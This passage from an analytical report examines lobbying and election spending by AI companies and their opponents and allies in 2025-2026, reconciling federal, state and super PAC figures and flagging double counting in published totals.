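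Google spent about $6.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft about $5 million, both roughly in line with recent years, according to Financial Times figures summarised in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The figures for Alphabet, Google's parent company, are higher because it also files through other subsidiaries. For the first quarter of 2026, Munis gives $4.13 million for Alphabet, about $400,000 more than a year earlier, while Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives $2.9 million for Google. Either measure is usable, but using one for 2025 and the other for 2026 would falsely suggest a large change in spending.

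Issue One also totals spending by a larger group of 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their leading trade associations. It came to $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, 10 per cent more than in the first half of 2025. Adding the associations counts some money twice, because companies' totals should already include the lobbying part of their association dues. The effect is small here, since two of the associations, TechNet and NetChoice, together spent $500,000 in the second quarter.

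### Wider counts of AI lobbying

Thousands of lobbyists work on AI for organisations that do not build AI models. Tanglis and O'Grady counted the organisations and individual lobbyists in federal lobbying reports that mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. The number of organisations lobbying on these subjects rose from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025.

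| Year | Lobbyists reporting work on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

The number of AI lobbyists grew by 66 per cent in 2023, 40 per cent in 2024 and 15 per cent in 2025. Most of the increase therefore came before the AI companies' own spending rose sharply. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91, and Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association were also among the largest employers. Software and services companies accounted for 30 per cent of the AI lobbying by corporations.

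These counts measure how widely AI has spread through lobbying, but they are a poor measure of how intense the lobbying is. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. A hospital group that added "artificial intelligence" to a long list of health matters would enter the count without spending anything extra. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a keyword search also misses some lobbying, for example when a filer writes "energy infrastructure" and means data centres.

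Bloomberg Government put AI lobbying in 2025 at almost $130 million. Its reporters searched the filings of outside lobbying firms for AI-related words and added up the income in every filing that matched. They left out the reports that companies and associations file for themselves. The total therefore excludes OpenAI's $890,000 report for the last quarter of 2025, but it includes any part of that sum that OpenAI paid to outside firms whose filings mentioned AI.

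The method overstates AI lobbying in other ways. Firms do not divide their fees by issue, so if a client paid a firm $100,000 to work on taxes, trade and AI, the full $100,000 counts as AI lobbying. The search terms include "robotics", "self-driving", "internet of things" and "smart glasses", which have little to do with the risks that worry safety advocates. The clients also include organisations in conflict with AI companies, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger protection for copyrighted music and paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs AI companies, paid outside lobbyists $1 million.

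The $130 million is therefore more useful for measuring change than for setting an upper or lower limit on the AI industry's lobbying spending. Bloomberg Government counted almost $420 million in AI-related fees from 2019 to 2025, nearly $300 million of it since the start of 2023. That leaves an average of about $30 million a year for 2019 to 2022, less than a quarter of the 2025 figure.

Total federal lobbying has also been growing. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* puts reported spending at $4.41 billion in 2023, $4.60 billion in 2024 and $5.33 billion in 2025. The 15.9 per cent rise in 2025 was the largest in any year since the series began in 2007. OpenAI's lobbying grew by about 70 per cent that year and Anthropic's more than quadrupled, so the general trend does not fully explain either increase. Total reported spending in the first three quarters of 2026 was $4.33 billion,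 a pace about 8 per cent above that of 2025. The 10 per cent growth in Issue One's group of technology companies and associations is close to that.

Outside lobbying firms earned about $2.8 billion from all clients in 2025. Bloomberg Government's AI total is less than 5 per cent of that, even though it counts the full fee for any report that matches its AI search terms. By contrast, 26 per cent of lobbyists reported work on AI, which suggests that AI was a small part of the job for many of them, although the two counts use different search terms.

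### Why POGO's total is higher than the companies' own

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter. This implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million.

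The companies' own reports for the second quarter give a lower figure:

$1.97 million + $1.20 million + $1.25 million = $4.42 million

The difference is about $1.7 million, or 38 per cent of what the companies reported, which is too large to be explained by rounding. It could have arisen if POGO added outside firms' reports to the companies' reports, which would count the firms' fees twice.

POGO puts the three companies' spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million. The table's figures for the same companies add up to about $14.1 million for 2024 and 2025 and $8.3 million for the first half of 2026. Adding all of POGO's $7.5 million for the third quarter brings the total to about $30 million, still $7 million short. That gap is too large to come from a late correction to one report, but it could arise if POGO included outside fees every quarter.

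The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* appears to contain the same error. It puts Anthropic's spending at $180,000 in the first quarter of 2024 and $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025, but Anthropic itself reported $100,000 and $840,000 for those quarters.

Known contracts with outside firms are small, which is some reason for doubt. Aquia Group reported $240,000 from Anthropic over four filings, or $60,000 a filing, according to Congress.wiki. Congress.wiki's *NVIDIA Corporation* lists $320,000 from Nvidia to The Nickles Group over four filings, or $80,000 a filing. At those rates, $1.7 million in one quarter would require 21 to 28 contracts, or seven to nine for each company. That is a lot of contracts, though larger firms may well charge more.

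Subcontracting could explain some of the difference. When one lobbying firm hires another for a client, both may report the money as income and the client reports it as an expense, so the same dollar can appear three times. Separate legal entities also complicate the totals. Bloomberg Government, for example, had to combine filings for OpenAI LLC and OpenAI OpCo LLC. Double counting is still the most likely explanation for most of the gap. Adding up every outside firm's second-quarter report for the three companies would show whether it explains the gap, because the fees should total roughly $1.7 million if it does.

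If outside fees inflated the third-quarter total by the same 38 per cent, the three companies actually spent about $5.4 million. Double counting would affect POGO's growth rates less. If outside firms' share of spending stayed about the same, it would raise both quarters' totals in proportion and leave the 23 per cent increase unchanged.

LegiList avoids double counting by using, for each organisation and year, only the larger of the organisation's own reported total and the sum of its outside firms' fees. This also works for companies with no lobbyists of their own, such as Anthropic in 2023, because their outside firms' fees are the only record. Adding the two kinds of report for the whole country in 2025 would have given $6.16 billion instead of $5.33 billion, an overstatement of about 15 per cent.

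Amended reports can lead to double counting. Anthropic first reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and later amended the figure to $920,000, and both reports remain on the public record. Counting both would raise its total for the year from $3.13 million to $4.04 million.

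## State lobbying and state election spending

California, New York and Illinois passed the country's frontier safety laws, so companies that wanted to stop or weaken those laws had to work in state capitals. Federal lobbying reports don't show most of that effort, because they either leave out ordinary state lobbying or combine it with other lobbying in a single total.

### What filers must disclose

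Companies and groups that employ lobbyists in California must file quarterly reports with the state. State law requires random audits of 25% of these employers and of lobbying firms every two years, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1404*. Penalties for late filing can be small. *Lobbying Second Quarter Update*, from the state's Fair Political Practices Commission, includes a fine of $2,764 for a group that failed to file four reports on time.

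California filers list the bills they lobbied on by number but do not break down their spending by bill. Each new legislature reuses the numbers, and California Target Book, a reference service on the state's politics, warns that a search for one bill may return filings about an older one. Its data include a report by the nonprofit TechEquity Collaborative for the first quarter of 2025 that lists SB 1047, months after Newsom vetoed it. TechEquity favours AI regulation, so counting every filing that mentions SB 1047 as opposition would probably misclassify this one.

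In California, lobbying firms and their clients file separate reports. The firms' reports leave out the pay and expenses of companies' own lobbyists, as Capitol Weekly's *Spending on lobbying firms topped $550 million* points out, so the employers' reports are the better starting point. The employers' reports also include some payments for public campaigns, which federal filers can leave out under Method A.

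New York requires lobbyists to report every two months and their clients to report twice a year. These reports, too, name bills without showing how much was spent on each. But the state's public records include lobbying contracts, which sometimes describe the work in more detail than a quarterly total could.

### Lobbying on SB 1047 and SB 53

Google reported spending more than $10.7 million on lobbying in California in the third quarter of 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. That was the largest quarterly total from any filer in a decade, according to CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit newsroom that covers the state's government. Google opposed SB 1047, but that alone doesn't show that it spent the whole sum on defeating the bill.

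Most of this spending probably had little to do with AI safety. Google gave $7 million to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association for coalition building and grassroots campaigns. In the same months, it was fighting AB 886, which would have made technology platforms pay news outlets (Bloomberg Government, *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California*, 2024). If the two associations' campaigns were about other bills, Google had about $1 million left for SB 1047 and everything else. Its report for the quarter lists more than 30 bills (CalMatters, 2024). Meta, which reported spending nearly $366,000, also had a stake in AB 886 and had threatened to remove news posts from Facebook and Instagram if it had to pay for them.

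The table shows reported lobbying spending in California. The annual figures for companies come from a CalMatters analysis in Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). The trade groups' figures come from *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter by Tech Oversight, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies. A dash means these sources give no figure.

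| Filer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $366,000 in the third quarter | at least $4.6 million |
| Google | more than $10.7 million in the third quarter | more than $3.5 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | – | $300,000 |
| Anthropic | none reported | more than $200,000 |
| OpenAI | nearly $140,000 | more than $155,000 |
| Chamber of Progress | – | about $200,000 in the first half |
| TechNet | – | about $200,000 in the first half |
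| CCIA | – | $60,000 in the first half |
| American Innovators Network | – | $40,000 in the first half |

Meta spent far more in 2025, the year of SB 53, than in any other year since it began lobbying in California in 2010. Google's spending fell by at least two-thirds from 2024, when the payments to the two associations had inflated it. Meta and Google together account for more than 90 per cent of the roughly $8.8 million that the five companies in the table reported for 2025.

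The companies that SB 53 affected most directly spent little on lobbying in California. In 2025, OpenAI spent about 5 per cent as much there as it did on federal lobbying, and Anthropic about 6 per cent. Meta spent about 17 per cent as much. Leaving out California would therefore barely change an estimate of OpenAI's or Anthropic's lobbying spending, but it would reduce Meta's by more.

Not all of this money was spent opposing SB 53. San Francisco Public Press reports that Anthropic spent $200,000 to influence the bill, but that was the company's total for the year on all California matters, and Anthropic ended up supporting the bill. Andreessen Horowitz also has large investments in cryptocurrency, and CalMatters treats the firm's record $300,000 as part of that industry's push in Sacramento. But SB 1047 had already drawn the firm into the fight over frontier models. Pluribus News reported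 that the bill "activated the venture capital industry", and one of the firm's partners criticised it on a podcast in June 2024.

Much of the 2025 spending seems to have come late in the year. By mid-September Google had disclosed nearly $700,000 of lobbying in California, according to The Markup (2025). Those disclosures covered only January through June, so Google must have spent about $2.8 million in the second half of the year, four times as much as in the first. The legislature passed SB 53 in September but also decided many other technology bills in those weeks.

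Some of those bills concerned data centres. Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, reported that technology companies spent at least $2.5 million lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of the year, and counted the defeat of rules on data centres' energy use among their biggest wins. TechNet also paid for advertisements against AB 1064, a bill on chatbots for children, which, like data centres, fall outside safety advocacy.

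A company can also fight a bill without taking a public position on it. The Markup found that Google paid groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce to influence AB 566, a privacy bill on which Google had not publicly taken a side. If a company did the same with an AI safety bill, its name would not appear among the bill's official opponents.

California also records behested payments, donations that companies make to nonprofits at an official's request. Meta made 34 in 2025, totaling $1.245 million, at the request of Newsom and legislators from both parties. Google made one, for $10,000, at the request of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Such payments may earn goodwill, but it would be strange to count a donation as spending against a bill when the bill's author requested it.

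### Lobbying on the RAISE Act

The best-documented opponent in New York is the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms that includes Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2025 it opposed the RAISE Act and other AI bills in a memo prepared for legislators, according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). The network said in the memo that it supported "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications" but that these bills went much too far.

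The network signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms to work in Albany and around the state that year, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, which drew on state disclosure records. One contract, with the firm J Strategies, covered "hyperlocal activation services", including online petitions, community outreach and recruiting people to speak up for "responsible AI". The $250,000 figure is the value of the contracts, not the amount paid, and the contracts cover more than one bill.

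The network also advertised to voters, spending almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the RAISE Act from late June 2025 and between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook advertisements from June to early August. Transformer took these figures from advertising records, not lobbying reports. The network also advertised on X, which does not publish what advertisers spend. Contracts and known advertising total at least $367,000.

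Fewer figures are available for the other opponents. NetChoice lobbied unsuccessfully against the bill in the legislature and then pressed Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The Chamber of Progress also asked her for a veto. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, backed the veto campaign, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had increased their state lobbying since 2023 and concentrated their New York spending on "bills like the RAISE Act". The filings probably don't allow much more precision, since neither company has to disclose how much it spent on this bill.

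Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, told Transformer that he had not seen lobbying so intense since social media companies tried to stop one of his bills two years earlier. That comparison matters for *r*, the induced share of opposing money, because technology companies evidently fought hard in Albany over a bill on children's use of social media with no AI safety campaign to provoke them.

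The opponents had about six months to try to influence the governor, because in New York she can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. Both sides helped raise money for her during that time. A fundraiser that Bores co-hosted in October brought in nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election, according to San Francisco Public Press, which cites the *New York Times*. Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, who runs the trade group Tech:NYC. None of these donations would appear in a lobbying report. The supporters' October fundraiser raised about as much as the American Innovators Network's lobbying contracts were worth, although donations to a governor and fees to lobbyists serve different purposes.

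Spending is also a poor measure of how many people took each side. Of 79 letters that groups and individuals sent to legislators about the original bill, 73 supported it.

### Meta's state super PACs

Meta put $65 million into super PACs to help elect state politicians who favour light regulation of AI. It gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a California committee. It funded the California committee in July 2025, the same month the Senate struck out the federal moratorium. A Meta spokesperson told CalMatters that the California money would back candidates of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry".

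Meta's net contribution was $40 million, because the two groups returned part of the $65 million. The American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million in July and August 2026, and the California committee returned $3 million in August, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which summarises a *New York Times* report. The refunds left $23 million with the first group and $17 million with the second. Meta called them "adjustments" and did not explain them.

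The lower figure is the better estimate of advertising. The higher one may still matter if the unspent money influenced legislators. Catherine Bracy, the founder of TechEquity, told CalMatters that legislators "see that war chest" and worry that a company might spend it against them. Her group wants more AI regulation, and she offered no example of a changed vote.

Anastasakos says that Meta spread its money over four super PACs, but its contributions to two of them already add up to $65 million. The other two probably received their money through one of those two. If so, adding up what all four raised would count some of Meta's money twice.

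Timing creates a similar problem. CalMatters (2026) found that technology companies spent $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, about as much as the oil and gas industry. Oil and gas companies spent almost all of their money on lobbying, while more than $25 million of the technology total was Meta's contributions to committees, mainly its own, which could save the money for the 2026 elections. Adding the $39 million to the committees' 2026 spending would count many of the same dollars twice.

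### Outside money in California's legislative races

An individual can give a candidate for California's legislature at most $5,900 per election, but independent expenditures have no limit. Two new groups made such expenditures in 2026. California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million, and Grow California, funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. Both backed moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones. Wolffe (2026), in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*, calculates that the two groups made 30 per cent of all independent expenditures on legislative races.

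Shortly before the election, Johnson and Kimelman (2026) reported a lower share in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, finding that technology interests had made at least 20 per cent of the contributions to outside groups active in legislative races. The two figures are compatible because Johnson and Kimelman measured donations to the groups, which might save the money or use it in other contests, while Wolffe measured the groups' spending on these races.

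Spending on the races has risen quickly.

| Election year | Spending on California legislative races |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $74.2 million |
| 2024 | nearly $100 million |
| 2026, to 29 October | more than $128 million |

Spending rose by about $54 million, or 73 per cent, from 2022 to 2026. Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on the 2026 races, by Wolffe's count, but the totals alone do not show that spending would have stayed flat without this money. Spending had already grown by about $26 million between 2022 and 2024, before California Leads existed. Another increase of that size would have brought the 2026 figure to about $126 million, close to what groups actually spent by late October. Two earlier elections are weak evidence of a trend, and one of them was in a presidential year. Some of the technology money may also have replaced money from other business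 donors.

The race for Assembly District 67, in Orange and Los Angeles counties, attracted donors with many different interests. Between 9 April and the primary on 2 June, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Ada Briceño, a labour leader, and promoting a fellow Democrat, Mark Pulido. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Briceño used to work in hotels, which compete with Airbnb. Two card rooms, which are gambling businesses, spent $500,000 to support her. Pulido got through the primary and won the seat in November. A bill on catastrophic risk from AI may have motivated some of these donors, but the spending totals don't separate that motive from their interests in labour law, short-term rentals or cryptocurrency.

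Johnson and Kimelman note that companies were trying to shape half a dozen bills on data centres as well as rules for AI itself. More than 50 bills to regulate AI were before the legislature in the session that began in December 2024, and most were not frontier safety bills. Wealthy investors were also spending millions of dollars against a proposed wealth tax.

At least nine Democrats with business backing won, though the money did not necessarily decide those races. According to the analysts in KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*, the technology groups mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. A group can change the outcome of a primary there by backing one Democrat over another, as Briceño believes happened to her, or it can back the likely winner. Money could also backfire. A super PAC with two billionaire donors spent nearly $4 million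 supporting the opponent of Jackie Elward, a union-backed Democrat in the North Bay, but Elward campaigned against the donors and won.

### Obstacles to a national total

National trackers of AI election money focus on federal races. According to Tech Influence Watch, a project by the writer Molly White, AI-focused committees had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million in federal contests by mid-August 2026 (cited in Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Those totals exclude spending on state candidates, including the $41 million that California Leads and Grow California spent on legislative races.

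Adding the state figures by hand can count the same money twice. For example, Google's lobbying report includes its $7 million payment to CCIA, which then spent money on the campaign. Election committees can also pass money to one another. Adding Meta's net $40 million to the $17 million that California Leads spent would give $57 million, but that total is too high if Meta's own California committee gave money to California Leads. California Leads had just over $9.5 million in the bank at the end of 2025, so it must have raised at least about $7 million more to spend $17 million. An analyst would have to trace each new contribution to its source.

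States differ in how often they require lobbying reports, what they count and how much of a contract they publish. Meta publishes lists of its state contributions and links to its lobbying disclosures, which would help in tracking that company. No equivalent exists for the whole industry, which also works through trade associations, investors and coalitions of start-ups. The Markup cites the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, as saying that Google has increased its lobbying in many states besides California.

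Even a complete set of filings would not show what the lobbyists asked for. San Francisco Public Press requested records of Wiener's contacts with industry while legislators were weakening SB 53. He did not respond, and legislative officials refused because California exempts lawmakers' correspondence from disclosure. In Illinois, companies' positions on SB 315 are easier to find than their spending. Counting all lobbying on the bill as opposition would wrongly include any by OpenAI and Anthropic, which supported it.

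## The federal super PACs on both sides

Super PACs that advertise in federal races must report their donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so their money is easier to trace than state lobbying money. Two rival networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. Published totals for the larger one, Leading the Future, range from $37.6 million to more than $140 million, mainly because they measure different things.

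### Who pays for Leading the Future

Leading the Future's main super PAC, set up on 15 August 2025, collects nearly all the network's donations and passes money to affiliates that buy the advertisements. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter rules on election money, states in its *Complaint* (2026) that American Mission, registered on 20 August, backs Republicans and Think Big, registered in October 2025, backs Democrats. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favour data centres in mid-October 2026. The network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns against stricter AI rules.

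The super PACs have very few donors. The table is based on the complaint and on Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from Molly White's tracker of technology money in politics.

| Donor | Amount | When | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, through its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $50 million | August 2025 and February 2026 | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna | $25 million | September 2025 | Leading the Future |
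| Ron Conway, investor | $500,000 | October 2025 | Think Big |
| A company linked to Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of Palantir | $250,000 | 2025 | American Mission |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | 2025 | Leading the Future |

These gifts total about $75.9 million, 99 per cent of it from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. OpenAI is not on the list. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity and that OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. The Brockmans' $25 million therefore does not belong in a total of company spending, although one of them is OpenAI's president and has a large stake in how governments regulate it.

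### Claims and receipts

The largest totals come from the network itself. When it launched, a *Washington Post* headline put its funds at "$100M and Counting". At the end of January 2026, the network said its super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million in cash, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) that the network was claiming more than $140 million by mid-April.

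FEC filings support only part of this. The main committee reported receipts of $50.3 million for 2025, and the gifts from Conway and Lonsdale's company bring the total for the three super PACs that existed then to about $51 million. They had about $50 million left at the end of the year, so they had spent little more than $1 million. If the whole network had raised $125 million and had $70 million left, it had spent $55 million. Build American AI and other groups that do not report to the FEC could have spent the other $54 million or so in about four months, but it seems more likely that the $125 million included pledges. Andreessen Horowitz's second $25 million, for example, did not arrive until 11 February 2026.

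Campaign Legal Center also counts that gift twice in its complaint. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers the first quarter of 2026, lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz's management company, followed by $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz. The two smaller entries only show how the partners divide the gift, and the committee's total for the quarter is $25 million, not $50 million. The complaint lists $25 million from each founder and another $50 million from the firm. With the other donors, its list adds up to $125.1 million, and the complaint says that investors have put "over $125 million" into the network. Without the repeated $50 million, the list comes to $75.1 million, which matches Citation Needed's figure for the main committee. The complaint's figure therefore doesn't confirm the network's own claim of $125 million, even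 though the two match.

### Transfers, spending and cash

Transfers between the network's committees can also inflate a spending total. In the first quarter of 2026, the main committee paid out $13.4 million. It gave $5 million each to American Mission and Think Big, and $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee that has supported Byron Donalds for governor. About $350,000 went to running costs. Adding up every committee's payments would count the $10 million for the two super PACs twice, once when the main committee transfers it and again when they spend it on advertising.

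The main committee gave the two affiliates another $20 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It had already given them $10 million in 2025 and $10 million in early 2026, so its transfers reached $40 million by the end of June. Citation Needed's total of $80.8 million "raised" counts one of these transfers twice. It adds Think Big's $5.5 million to the main committee's $75.1 million, but $5 million of Think Big's money came from the main committee.

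The network's independent expenditures in federal races had reached $37.6 million when Citation Needed updated its page in the second half of October. Think Big spent $18.7 million, American Mission $16.3 million and Building the Future $2.5 million. Half of the total supported Republicans and 28 per cent supported Democrats. Almost all of the remaining $8.2 million was spent opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, and the network spent nothing opposing Republicans.

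Sources differ on how much money was left. Citation Needed shows no cash remaining. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the news site The Intercept, gives $34 million across the network as of its latest report. The $34 million figure is much more plausible, because donations of $75.9 million less $37.6 million of independent expenditures leave about $38 million for running costs, state races and remaining cash.

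| Date | What the figure measures | Amount | Groups covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Funds announced at launch | $100 million "and Counting" | Whole network |
| End of 2025 | Claimed fundraising | $125 million | Whole network |
| End of 2025 | Receipts in FEC filing | $50.3 million | Main committee |
| End of 2025 | Claimed cash | $70 million | Whole network |
| End of 2025 | Cash in FEC filings | about $50 million | Three super PACs |
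| 31 March 2026 | Cash in FEC filing | $51.1 million | Main committee |
| Mid-April 2026 | Claimed fundraising | more than $140 million | Whole network |
| 30 June 2026 | Transfers to American Mission and Think Big since launch | $40 million | Main committee |
| 30 June 2026 | Cash in FEC filing | $31.5 million | Main committee |
| Late October 2026 | Donations, without transfers | $75.9 million | Federal super PACs |
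| Late October 2026 | Independent expenditures | $37.6 million | Federal super PACs |
| Late October 2026 | Cash at latest report | $34 million | Whole network, according to The Intercept |

An estimate of induced opposition should start from the $37.6 million of independent expenditures. This figure counts each dollar once, when it leaves the network to pay for a message about a particular candidate. Its main weakness is leaving out polling, general consulting and state races. A broader measure is the total the super PACs had paid out, about $42 million, calculated by subtracting the cash they still held from the donations they had received.

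An analyst who thinks unspent money also frightens legislators could use the $75.9 million in donations as a high estimate. That figure already includes the $37.6 million, so the two should not be added. The $140 million claim is unsuitable even as a high estimate because it mixes money received with possible pledges. A final estimate should use the committees' post-election reports, which also cover the last weeks of the campaign, instead of the October figures.

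### The Public First network

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the rival network, which they launched in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. It has the same party split, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans and a bipartisan super PAC, Public First. But most of its money goes first to its nonprofit, Public First Action, whereas Leading the Future's donors give mainly to a super PAC.

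Outsiders therefore cannot check most of Public First Action's fundraising figures. By February 2026 the group said it had raised nearly $50 million and was aiming for $75 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). On 30 June it said it had passed $80 million, a quarter of it raised in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Three weeks later Anthropic announced another $20 million, which would bring the total above $100 million unless the June figure already included that pledge.

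| Date | What the figure measures | Amount | Groups covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claimed fundraising | nearly $50 million | Unclear whether nonprofit or super PACs |
| February 2026 | Fundraising goal | $75 million | Public First Action |
| To 31 March 2026 | Transfers from nonprofit to super PACs | at least $5.5 million | Three super PACs |
| Mid-April 2026 | Claimed cash | more than $50 million | Public First Action |
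| April to June 2026 | Transfers from nonprofit | nearly $10 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| 30 June 2026 | Claimed fundraising | more than $80 million | Public First Action |
| 30 June 2026 | Cash in FEC filings | about $2.1 million | Three super PACs |
| July 2026 | Independent expenditures | $20.8 million | Three super PACs |
| To 26 October 2026 | Spending on general-election races | $1.1 million | Three super PACs |

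The July spending figure comes from Citation Needed's *Networks*, which at that point also put the three super PACs' fundraising at $9.2 million. That is less than half of what they had spent, so the fundraising figure must be incomplete. It may leave out some of the nonprofit's transfers, or it may be older than the spending figure, since super PACs report large advertising purchases within a day or two but donations and cash only monthly or quarterly.

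The two networks were much closer in spending than in disclosed donations. By July, Leading the Future had made $24.7 million in independent expenditures, only about a fifth more than Public First. In April, when Public First's super PACs had disclosed $3.48 million of spending, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* suggested the group might be a "paper tiger". Its spending then rose sixfold in about three months. Roughly $13 million of Public First's July total supported Bores, an estimate based on the $21.3 million that the two networks together spent for and against him.

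Leading the Future drew further ahead later in the year. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races, nearly seven times Public First's $1.1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an article in The Intercept, puts the two networks' spending on primaries at $50.7 million. Adding both sides' general-election spending brings the total to $59.2 million. Citation Needed's figures come to $59.5 million when Public First's $1.1 million is added to its July total. This close agreement is another reason to trust figures for independent expenditures more than claims about fundraising.

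The Public First network supports candidates who favour safety rules, so its spending is a cost of advocacy and should be left out of *S*, the reported spending used to calculate opposition. Counting it as industry spending against regulation would inflate Leading the Future's $37.6 million by more than half.

### Anthropic's gifts and their conditions

Anthropic is the only publicly named donor to Public First Action. When it announced its first $20 million on 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. The announcement listed transparency rules for developers, controls on chip exports and opposition to preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. It mentioned no limit on election spending. Many news outlets assumed the money would pay for campaigns, and Bloomberg Government reported the gift under the headline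 *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

That assumption was wrong. In April, an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had barred Public First Action from using its first $20 million gift to influence federal elections. Transformer had asked whether the gift complied with a law that forbids government contractors to make political contributions. When Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift on 21 July, it said that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

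Restricted money can still help pay for elections indirectly. If a nonprofit receives $20 million from Anthropic for public education and $20 million from other donors without conditions, it can use Anthropic's gift for the education work and send other donors' money to super PACs. On the usual reading of the tax rules, a 501(c)(4) group must also keep election work below half of its spending, so spending more on education may allow it to spend more on elections. Anthropic's $40 million should therefore not be counted as election spending, but it may have increased how much Public First could spend on elections.

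Some of the restricted money may pay for messages that look much like campaign ads. Public First Action ran an ad that praised Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked New Jersey voters to urge him to support AI safeguards. The ad did not tell them how to vote, so it did not necessarily count as election work. In July the nonprofit also announced a $15 million project to win support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

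Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money in May to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The super PAC raised about $3.4 million that quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, a conventional political committee that gives directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 each per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

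Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action total about 11 times the $3.5 million it reported spending on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, so lobbying reports leave out most of its political money. Citation Needed notes that critics accuse Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business. Even if they are right, the gifts supported safety rules and should not be counted as opposition to safety advocacy.

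Totals for the whole industry often hide this difference. In September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put donations from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and undisclosed-money groups at more than $180 million, including Anthropic's. Leading the Future's claimed $140 million plus Anthropic's $40 million comes to about that much, but so does Leading the Future's $75.9 million in disclosed donations plus Anthropic's $40 million and the $65 million that Meta originally gave to its own super PACs. The amount opposed to regulation would differ between the two sums, so the total is of little use for an estimate without a list of its parts.

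### Nonprofits with undisclosed donors

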